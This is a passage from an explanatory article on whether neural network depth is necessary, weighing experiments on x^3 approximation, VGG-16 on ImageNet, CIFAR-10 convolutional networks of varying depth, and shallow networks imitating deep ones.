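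These results show that ordinary training can leave much of a small network's capacity unused, but not that the function requires depth. A depth-2 network with the same 20 neurons can have 21 linear pieces, and the best approximation to $x^3$ with 21 pieces has a squared error of about $5\times10^{-8}$, slightly lower than the deep network's. Five layers are too few for exponential growth in the number of pieces to give a large advantage over 20 neurons in one layer.

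The method had less effect on image classification. Milkert and colleagues used it in the final layers of VGG-16, an image-recognition network, and retrained those layers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy rose faster at first than with standard training but ended up about the same. They suggest that such problems may not need very precise decision boundaries.

### Depth on natural images

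Malach and Shalev-Shwartz also trained convolutional networks of different depths on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, had one to five layers of $5\times5$ filters. Accuracy improved gradually with depth, and even the shallowest networks did far better than the 10% expected from guessing. These results resembled those for the coarse fractals. The paper also cites earlier ImageNet results in which the correct class was among the top five guesses 25% of the time for a network with one hidden layer and 60% of the time for one with three layers.

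These results are evidence against an extreme separation, in which shallow networks can do no better than chance, but not evidence that good accuracy requires exponential width at low depth. Adding a layer of the same width also adds parameters and lets neurons in the new layer respond to a larger part of the image. With $5\times5$ filters, a neuron in the first layer responds to a $5\times5$ patch, and one in the second layer responds to a $9\times9$ patch. Keeping the number of parameters fixed would require narrower layers, so depth would still not be the only difference.

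The deeper network may also simply be easier to train. Another NeurIPS reviewer cited work by Ba and Caruana indicating that shallow networks can often learn to imitate a trained deep network with little loss of accuracy. When this works, suitable weights existed for the shallow network, but training on the original labels did not find them.

The input distribution of natural images is unknown, so researchers cannot check whether it satisfies the conditions of a particular theorem. The theorems for fixed depths also describe how the required width grows with the dimension $d$, while a comparison on one dataset usually has a single value of $d$. Synthetic targets, such as the hierarchical ones that Dandi and colleagues used, avoid both problems because the experimenter chooses the distribution and can increase $d$ while measuring the width needed for a fixed error. However, the measured width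 is only an upper bound on the width a shallow network needs, because better training might succeed with fewer neurons.
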